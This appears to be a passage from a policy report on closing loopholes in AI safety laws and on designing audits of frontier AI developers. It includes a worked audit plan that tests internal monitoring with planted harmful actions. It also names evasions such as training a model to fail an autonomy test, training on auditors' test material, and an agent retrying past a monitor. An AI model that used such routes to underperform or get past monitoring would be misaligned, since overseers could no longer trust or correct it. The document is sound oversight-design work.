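Interpreting a law by its purpose works badly when the law has several purposes, as SB 53 does. Drafters can reduce the problem by stating the purpose of individual clauses. For instance, California's clause on outside assessors could require developers to describe how they use assessors "so that someone with no stake in the release can find errors in the risk assessment". A framework stating only that the company "may" consult experts would then be much harder to defend. However, legislators sometimes leave a purpose vague because they couldn't agree on it, and a bill that had to state the purpose of every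 clause might not pass.

### Clauses against circumvention

An anti-circumvention clause forbids conduct that defeats a law's purpose, even if no specific rule covers it. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from splitting up their services to stay below the Act's thresholds. It also bars them from undermining their duties through contractual, commercial or technical means or interface design. Article 8 requires a platform's compliance measures to be effective in achieving the Act's objectives.

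A similar clause in SB 53 could forbid developers from splitting a training project across models mainly to keep each one below 10^26 operations. This would cover a teacher and student model that a company had separated for that reason. It wouldn't help with a gap in the law that the company hadn't set out to exploit, because the clause would forbid only deliberate circumvention.

Tax law has used such clauses the longest. An EU directive requires member states to ignore a company's arrangement if it isn't genuine and one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the object of the tax law. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, is narrower. Before applying it, the tax authority must obtain an opinion from a panel of independent experts, and it must show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The panel's first opinion,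 in 2017, went against a scheme for rewarding employees with gold bullion, which was similar to the fine-wine bonuses that British firms had once used.

Critics of these clauses fear that officials will use them to punish whatever they dislike. An AI regulator with such a broad power could pressure a company for political reasons, or spare one it wanted to help. The British rule limits that danger by putting the burden of proof on the tax authority and bringing in outsiders before it acts. In Canada, if it is unclear whether a taxpayer has abused the law, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt. Because of these protections, the rules mainly catch the most artificial schemes.

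The effect of anti-avoidance clauses is hard to measure, because a scheme that an adviser decides not to sell leaves no record. Tests that depend on a company's purpose are also hard to apply to AI, because outsiders can rarely tell why a developer trained two models instead of one. A legislature could let the regulator order a correction whenever a developer's conduct defeats the law's purpose, and require proof of intent only for a fine.

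### Apple's commission on outside purchases

In *Epic Games v. Apple*, a court enforced an order against conduct that Apple said the order's wording allowed. Apple takes 30% of most purchases in iPhone apps, and it used to forbid app developers to point customers to cheaper ways of paying. In 2021 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered Apple to stop prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that did so. The purpose was to let users make an informed choice.

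Apple allowed the links in January 2024, but charged a 27% commission on purchases that customers made within seven days of following one. The links had to use one of five templates, and could not look like buttons or appear where people were about to buy something in the app. Anyone who followed a link saw a warning screen. According to Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the appeal court, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025), Apple had considered one plan with tight restrictions and no commission, and another with a commission and few restrictions. It then adopted both the commission and the tight restrictions.

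A little arithmetic shows why the combination was so effective. Let *f* be Apple's commission on a linked purchase, *c* the cost of processing the payment, and *b* the share of customers who give up on the way to the developer's website. A developer keeps 70% of an in-app sale, so linking out pays only if

*(1 − b)(1 − f − c) > 0.70*

Suppose, for illustration, that processing a payment costs 5%.

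| Apple's commission | What the developer keeps from a $10 linked sale | Customers it can lose before linking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.50 | 26% |
| 10% | $8.50 | 18% |
| 27% | $6.80, against $7.00 in the app | None |

At a 27% commission, a developer loses money on every linked sale even if no customer abandons the purchase. At lower commissions, Apple could still make the links unprofitable by making them more awkward to use, and it had calculated how many customers would have to give up before developers were better off without the links. An order that capped only the commission, or regulated only the design, would have left Apple another way to defeat it.

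Apple argued that the order didn't mention commissions. One appeal judge seemed to see the point and asked at the hearing where commissions appeared in "that one-page injunction", Courthouse News reported. Epic's lawyer answered that a court didn't have to imagine every way Apple might evade its order.

Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding in December. Smith invoked the order's "spirit" but also relied heavily on its wording. To "prohibit" something can mean to hinder it severely, and the court held that a commission no sensible developer would pay did that. Two of the design restrictions broke the letter of the order, because Apple allowed no visible buttons and no calls to action outside its templates. The court assumed that the other three complied with the letter, but still found that Apple had acted to defeat the order. Apple's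 staff had chosen the phrase "external website" for the warning because it "sounds scary".

Dates helped to show Apple's bad faith. Apple cited a consultant's report from January 2024 as the basis for its commission, but the record suggested that it had picked the rate in July 2023.

Apple won one important point on appeal, when the court reversed Gonzalez Rogers's permanent ban on all commissions on linked purchases. The original order had ruled out only prohibitive commissions. The ban also failed as a civil contempt penalty, because a company must be able to end such a penalty by obeying the order. The court sent the question of what Apple may charge back to Gonzalez Rogers.

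In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal. Its order in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the review to whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't address the conduct. The Court has scheduled the argument for 11 January 2027.

Epic says the appeal court found a breach of the order's express terms, so the question of its spirit hardly arises, while Apple (2026) maintains that the finding depended on the spirit. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the US Solicitor General has formally taken no side but echoed Apple's position on that test. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft have joined the states in asking the Court to uphold the contempt ruling.

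Apple's best argument is that a contempt finding should not take a company by surprise. AEI points out that contempt is a grave finding, which led here to a referral for criminal investigation, and that most appeal courts therefore require a breach of clear text, so that the party had notice. Epic replied in November that Apple's standard would mean "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", as Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reported. Apple itself was probably not very surprised, since it expected from its own analysis that few developers would use the links. But a rule written for Apple would also apply to companies that had made an honest mistake.

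The appeal court's opinion contains a possible compromise. Quoting an older Supreme Court case, Smith wrote that a company that took "a calculated risk" must bear the burden of an order's uncertainty, at least where the aim is "remedial and not punitive". An AI law could similarly let a regulator rely on a rule's purpose when it orders a developer to change something, but allow fines only for breaking clear text or ignoring such an order. A developer could still profit from a loophole until the order arrived.

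The EU tried to address the same conduct in advance. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let app developers promote outside offers "free of charge". The Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting such offers, and Apple has challenged the decision. The more specific wording kept Apple from arguing that the text ignored fees, but Apple and the Commission still disagreed about which charges it excludes.

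### Requiring a result

A duty can specify the result a company must achieve and leave the method open. A law might require, for example, that a developer's monitoring stop at least 95% of the harmful actions that testers secretly plant in its systems. A company couldn't satisfy that duty with monitoring that exists only on paper, and would have less room to reinterpret words such as "adequate".

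Somebody other than the company would have to choose the planted actions, because the company could make them easy to spot. The duty would also be much weaker if the company chose the result it had to achieve. The EU Code of Practice lets providers define which systemic risks are acceptable, and ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* criticises this for leaving too much room for interpretation.

Results can also appear too late. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced many detailed requirements with standards for how a building should perform. Builders used new materials and designs, and in the following years thousands of homes leaked and rotted. Poor inspection and untreated timber also contributed. But people were already living in the homes by the time anyone could see that the walls let water in. A law that only required AI developers to avoid catastrophes would have a worse version of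 the same problem. Drafters need results that they can measure earlier, such as how quickly staff stop an escaped agent.

A strict duty to achieve a result can punish a careful company that was unlucky. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 softens many of its duties by requiring employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would suit frontier AI fairly well, because a developer knows much more than a regulator about what further precautions would have cost. The developer would also need to keep good records of the precautions it rejected.

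### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to manage the risks of illegal content and to protect children. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes that recommend detailed measures, and a service that adopts the measures recommended for a duty counts in law as having met that duty. It may use other measures, but it must record them and explain how they satisfy the Act.

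This gives companies, especially small ones, a certainty that a broad duty can't. But if a service's own risk assessment identifies a danger for which the code has no measure, the service can adopt the whole code, do nothing about that danger and still meet its duty. The Online Safety Act Network, which campaigns for stronger regulation, has criticised the Act for this. The Act's text supports the criticism, but the criticism doesn't show how many services have stopped at the minimum. The Act also makes the problem harder to solve, because it requires the measures in a code to be detailed enough for companies to know what they involve in practice, so Ofcom can't simply add a measure telling services to deal with any other serious risk they find.

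The EU's Code of Practice for AI gives companies weaker protection than European technical standards do, because the AI Act reserves the formal presumption of conformity for companies that follow the standards. Companies are still under pressure to sign the Code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports the law firm William Fry's view that companies outside the Code may face closer scrutiny.

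William Fry also found an omission in the Code's copyright chapter. An early draft required only reasonable efforts to avoid websites that infringe copyright, while the final text requires companies to exclude them. But the drafters removed a proposed duty to check the origin of copyrighted data obtained from third parties. A developer could therefore keep its own software away from a pirate site and then buy a dataset that someone else had copied from it. This would not breach the Code, though it might still breach copyright law.

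Legislators could end a company's safe harbour protection once it learns of a serious risk that the code doesn't address. On its own, this condition would reward companies for not looking for such risks, so the protection would also have to depend on a proper search for them. Companies would then lose some of the certainty that made the safe harbour attractive.

### Deciding when an interpretation counts

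These techniques do little to stop a developer from reinterpreting its own framework after the fact. SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing material changes may not apply, because the company can say that a new interpretation leaves the text unchanged. California could close this gap by treating any interpretation that removes a safeguard as a material change. Even then, the company could rely on the new interpretation for up to 30 days before publishing it.

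American securities law shows why timing matters. Since 2000, executives who trade while holding inside information have had a defence if the trade followed a written plan they adopted before learning that information. In 2009 the accounting researcher Alan Jagolinzer found that executives with such plans still tended to sell before bad news. The rule let them trade soon after adopting a plan. In December 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission made directors and officers wait at least 90 days before their first trade under a new plan, and required them to act in good faith.

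A waiting period would serve a similar purpose for safety frameworks. If a company has to publish its interpretation of a clause well before relying on it, the company often won't yet know which interpretation it will want, and outsiders will have time to object. A regulator could go further and approve interpretations in advance, as many tax authorities do when a taxpayer asks for a ruling. But a small regulator might approve interpretations it hadn't understood, and the company could then rely on them as a safe harbour.

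### Redrafting OpenAI's clause

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether a model with High cyber capability needed safeguards against misalignment even if it lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI's framework is unclear on this in more than one place. In a separate table of abilities it studies but doesn't yet formally track, OpenAI lists potential responses to long-range autonomy. One is to require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. That could apply to every such model, or only to those that are also autonomous. If OpenAI corrected only the disputed clause, either side could still cite this second passage.

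The following redraft keeps the exemption that OpenAI says it intended, but makes the company prove that it applies:

1. Before large-scale internal deployment of a model that OpenAI treats as having High cyber capability, OpenAI will put in place misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard.
2. OpenAI may omit them only if its evaluations show that the model lacks long-range autonomy. Inconclusive evaluations are not enough.
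3. OpenAI may rely on an interpretation of this clause only if it published the interpretation before the model's release.
4. If the clause still has two reasonable meanings, the one that requires the safeguards applies.
5. This clause prevails over any other passage about misalignment safeguards.

Point 2 would have settled most of the February dispute. OpenAI had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy, so it would have had to improve its monitoring or restrict its own use of the model.

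Point 3 is weak because it only requires the interpretation to be published before release. OpenAI published its interpretation on the day of the release, and could have met this requirement by posting it an hour earlier. The duty concerns use inside the company, which normally starts before the public gets the model, so OpenAI could use a model internally for months without the safeguards and publish a convenient interpretation the night before release. The deadline should instead be a fixed period, say 30 days, before large-scale internal use begins.

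A determined lawyer would find other ways round the redraft.

| Way to defeat the clause | Possible repair | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the model just below High | Treat it as High unless tests rule this out | Choose undemanding tests |
| Describe heavy internal use as a small trial | Define "large-scale" by number of staff or computing power | Stop just below the number |
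| Publish dozens of interpretations in advance, one for every occasion | Require a public reason for each one that removes a safeguard | Bury the important one among the others |
| Say the text is clear, so point 4 never applies | Let someone outside the company decide | Withhold the facts that the outsider needs |
| Use an autonomy test that almost every model fails | Name the test and the pass mark before training starts | Train the model to do badly on that test |
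| Delete the clause | Keep the old text for models already in training | Use the new text for the next model |

These repairs would expand a one-line clause to most of a page, and each would add new words to interpret. The redraft still seems worth having, because most of the remaining evasions require the company to do something that would look bad if it became public. A company can more easily defend a favourable reading of an unclear table than explain why it trained a model to fail an autonomy test.

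Careful wording cannot prevent a company from deleting a safeguard from its own framework. OpenAI has already left the misalignment safeguards out of the separate framework it uses for SB 53. A legislature could put the safeguards into the statute, or forbid developers to weaken a published commitment without the regulator's consent. The second option might lead developers to publish fewer commitments.

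### Overcautious companies and outdated text

Stricter wording can also discourage voluntary caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, on inconclusive evidence. If that rating automatically required expensive safeguards, OpenAI might wait for better evidence before giving a model that rating next time. The first repair in the table prevents this by requiring the High rating whenever tests can't rule it out. But companies can rarely prove that a capable model lacks an ability, so nearly every new model might need the full safeguards, including models that would mostly help people defend their computers.

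Whether doubt should favour the safeguard depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model really is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is and the company has omitted the safeguard, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. If we assume that the safeguard would prevent the whole loss, it is worth having when

*pL > C*

Suppose the safeguard costs $20 million and the loss would be $2 billion. The safeguard is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%, so a company that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. For a clause about the format of a report, the possible loss is small, and the same presumption would mostly waste money. Drafters should therefore reserve the presumption for clauses about severe harm. Canada's opposite presumption makes sense for tax, where a mistake in the taxpayer's favour usually just loses some revenue.

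The redraft could also go out of date because it depends on a named test for autonomy. Anthropic's models, for example, outgrew its quick tests of biological knowledge while the company was still using them. A legislature or regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the duty in the law and putting the test in a document that is easier to amend. The test could also expire, perhaps a year after its adoption, unless it was renewed or replaced. If it expired, the exemption would lapse and the safeguards would apply to every model with High cyber capability, so the company would have a reason to help keep the test current.

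## How to design audits of AI developers

Most of the fixes to OpenAI's clause work only if an outside auditor can see the company's records and test its models. But what auditors examine varies greatly from one audit to another, and a company could pass some audits by complying only with the letter of its commitments.

### Four things an audit can check

An auditor can check that:

- the required documents exist;
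- staff followed the procedures in them;
- the safeguards work;
- the remaining risk is acceptable.

Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored just within xAI's lenient limit on lying, shows why the scope of an audit matters. An auditor who checked only documents and procedures would have found a framework, a test and a score within the limit, and could truthfully have reported that xAI complied. To find the weakness, the auditor would also have had to ask whether the limit helped keep people in control of the model.

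Acceptable risk is the hardest of the four to judge, because none of the AI safety laws sets a maximum. Auditors have to use either the company's idea of acceptable risk or their own. A more modest task is to judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims about its risk and identify the assumptions they depend on.

### Levels of assurance

The most detailed current proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that auditors look at a company as a whole, because an accurate audit of a public chatbot could still miss a riskier model that only staff use. It also defines four levels of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion.

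| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
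| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus the hardware, with visits at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for every frontier developer and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the non-profit METR among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible when they wrote in January 2026, and they thought these might take until 2027 even with heavy investment.

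At level 1, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own account of how it works, so a company that complies only on paper is unlikely to be caught. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares its written policies with what staff did. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would reliably notice that a procedure had been ignored.

However, a company can get a high level of assurance for meeting a low standard. If its framework is full of phrases like "may consider", a level 4 audit would establish with near certainty that the company had followed the framework, even though following it required almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues treat the strictness of the standard as separate from the level of assurance, and they want auditors to judge companies against good industry practice as well as the companies' own policies, though few such practices are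 settled yet.

The proposal is based on experience in finance, aviation and other industries, and nobody has tried the whole scheme on an AI company. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or promote auditing, so they would gain from wider use of audits. They also criticise existing evaluations at length.

### Who chooses and pays

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund evaluators of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, but accept that this isn't enough, since an auditor may still hope the developer will hire it again. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, without choosing among them.

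Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits of ordinary risks because they lose money if they underestimate one. They have less reason to want accurate audits of catastrophic risks, where the damage could far exceed what they could pay. For those risks, it seems better to fund audits through a levy and have a regulator assign auditors at random, which is the arrangement closest to the one that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

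Rules on financial auditing often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, at equal fees, would need seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers, so auditors will need other work too. That work should not include advising the companies they audit, because they could then be judging controls they helped design.

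Governments could do the auditing themselves, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI and because most governments struggle to hire enough experts. Their own figures partly count against the second reason, since the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, while METR has at most about 50 employees.

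### Access to models and records

More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer. The signatories ask that these evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including access to unreleased models, internal data and private conversations with staff.

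Records of computing use are especially useful because they can reveal a project that nobody mentioned. Suppose a developer's chips performed 10^26 operations in a month, but the projects it listed account for only 6 × 10^25. The auditor then knows to ask what the other 40% was used for.

A developer might refuse to give auditors access to some records. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues would have AI auditors draw an adverse inference if the developer refuses without adequate reason, with arbitration for disputes. Without such a rule, withholding a damaging record would be safer for the developer than handing it over.

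### Tests the developer can't prepare for

A company that knows an auditor's test questions can train its model to answer them. Developers should promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test material. The auditor can add a distinctive string of text to the material, and if a later model can reproduce that string, the company has probably trained on the test. Auditors can also compare statistical signatures of the model they tested and the model the public uses to check whether they are the same. Such a comparison could have settled whether Google's Deep Think was running on a new model.

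Outsiders can't tell whether a secret test was any good. One compromise is for the auditor to file the questions and the pass mark with a regulator beforehand and publish them once they are no longer in use.

A second auditor with the same access should repeat a random part of the work and design some of its own tests, in case the first auditor's were badly chosen. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials, modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron scandal.

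### The wording of the opinion

A useful audit opinion gives the level of assurance, the version of the model, what the auditor tried and what the company kept out of scope. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "We found no evidence that the model can help with cyberattacks" means that skilled people tried for months or that one person tried for an afternoon. The opinion should also lapse when the company makes a major change, such as giving the model new tools.

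Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the auditor says whether the developer "substantially complied". It's sensible not to fail a company for filing one report a day late, but readers need to know what the auditor excused, so the opinion should list every breach, including minor ones. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but its comments should be published so readers can see whether it also pressed for a softer conclusion.

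The board and the regulator need the full report, but the public can have a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would let companies redact passages only temporarily and for specified reasons, such as security or privacy. An auditor who has read the full text can also say whether the redactions are reasonable, as METR did for Anthropic.

The US government doesn't plan to publish its framework for vetting AI models before their release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to game, but if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether they are strict.

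### Protected channels for staff

Employees often know that a procedure exists only on paper long before an auditor could. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company, and tell them each month what it has done about their report. But legislators removed contractors from these protections, and a company could set up the reporting channel and then neglect the reports.

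Whistleblower protection is broader in the EU. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors as well as employees and now applies to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also has its own reporting tool, so whistleblowers don't have to go through the company.

Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards for some disclosures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At the same rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from the maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million, which may not tempt an employee with valuable shares in the company. Auditors can learn some of the same things by interviewing staff in private, provided the auditors choose whom to interview.

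### What developers now have to do

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one. They are also excused if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 working days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is fair while evaluators are scarce, but a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that it had found nobody. A public list of qualified evaluators, kept by the AI Office, would make that harder.

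In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. (His firm represents such providers.) These requests aren't audits, and a company could answer them with well-written documents. But the regulator chooses the questions and can fine a company for a misleading answer.

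California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 before it passed, and New York's law doesn't require annual audits either. Illinois will require them from 2028, but each company will hire its own auditor.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made their newest promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The Accord goes beyond documents and procedures because the external auditor must assess whether the controls are working. However, it is voluntary, although Trump called it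 morally binding.

In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' minimum standards for their controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they may choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will check against.

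Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the industry, adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones.

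Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. That meets several of the Evaluator Forum's conditions, though Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Aswad asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

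Anthropic is also working with Accenture, which is a harder case. The Forum's letter says evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, but in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell services based on Anthropic's models. A critical report could reduce Accenture's revenue from that business, though Anthropic may account for only a small part of Accenture's total revenue.

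| Arrangement | What outsiders check | Who chooses them | An easy way to comply literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | The model's systemic risks | The company | Offer unattractive terms and report that nobody qualified applied |
| AI Office requests | The company's answers and documents | The regulator itself | Answer each question narrowly |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Substantial compliance, including with the company's own framework | The company | Write an undemanding framework |
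| White House Accord | Whether internal controls work | The company | Hire an auditor by the deadline and give it a narrow task |
| Anthropic and METR | The risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | The company | Leave the riskiest projects out of scope |

### Terms of reference for one commitment

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Suppose a developer formally promises to do this and to monitor every internal use of its models that involves tools. A regulator then appoints an auditor for three months, on terms such as these:

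1. **Purpose.** Find out whether the monitoring would stop a model that acted against the developer's intentions.
2. **Coverage.** Pick 300 uses at random from the company's records of computing jobs, and check that the monitor was running on each.
3. **Alerts.** Pick 100 top-priority alerts at random and establish from the original logs what staff did and when. A second auditor, who doesn't know what staff concluded, judges whether each alert was false.
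4. **Planted actions.** Carry out 181 harmful-looking actions in sealed-off copies of the company's systems, including at night and at weekends. One safety officer knows that the tests will happen, but not when.
5. **Interviews.** Speak alone with six people who handle alerts, chosen by the auditor from the staff rota.
6. **Failing opinion.** Fail the company if even one of the 300 uses had no monitor, if staff mishandled more than two of the 100 alerts, if more than four planted actions got through, or if the company withheld a relevant record or warned staff about the tests.

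The sample in point 2 comes from computing records because the monitor's log would leave out any use the monitor missed. If 1% of uses were unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

Point 3 deals with literal compliance. Staff could always meet the 30-minute limit by marking every alert as false after 29 minutes, and the logs would show full compliance. The second auditor would judge how many of those alerts were real.

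How many actions to plant depends on how much risk of error the regulator will accept. Suppose the monitoring should stop more than 95% of them. Under each of these three rules, a system that stops exactly 95% has only about a 5% chance of passing, but a good system's chance of passing differs greatly from rule to rule.

| Planted actions | Misses allowed | Chance that a system stopping 99% passes |
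|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

A short test would therefore fail many good companies, which is a strong argument for paying for the longer one.

Even a pass wouldn't show that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the monitoring stops 95% of attempts and an agent makes 20 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. And the auditor can plant only the kinds of action that people have thought of. In the opinion, the auditor should therefore state that the monitoring stopped nearly all the planted actions, and describe those actions, without calling the system safe.

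### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers can fairly object that each outsider given access could leak a model's weights or have them stolen. The auditor can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and devices, and by dividing the work so that few people see everything. Technical methods may eventually help too. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Some risk will remain for the most sensitive material, and the regulator has to weigh it against the risk of relying on the company's word.

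Trade secrets are a more manageable problem, because companies already show them to financial auditors and potential buyers under confidentiality agreements. But a few auditors may work for all the leading developers and carry ideas from one to another. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before auditors change jobs would help, though a long waiting period would exclude many of the few people who know the field.

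Cost is a weak objection to auditing large companies. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's full duties, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A delayed release could cost much more than the audit fee, so the auditor should start during training. A start-up with little revenue has a better case for a cheaper audit or for help from an industry levy.

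The shortage of qualified people is the most serious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They think this is probably enough to give every frontier developer a basic audit if academics and other firms help, but not enough to give every developer the most thorough kind. If a law requires more audits than good auditors can do, bad auditors will do the rest. Methods are also a problem. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them.

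A legislature can start by requiring audits of only a few commitments at the largest developers, then add more as auditors gain experience. Illinois has left time for this by delaying its audits until 2028. The signatories of the White House Accord gave themselves only four weeks to meet their deadline, and they will all be looking for the same few auditors.
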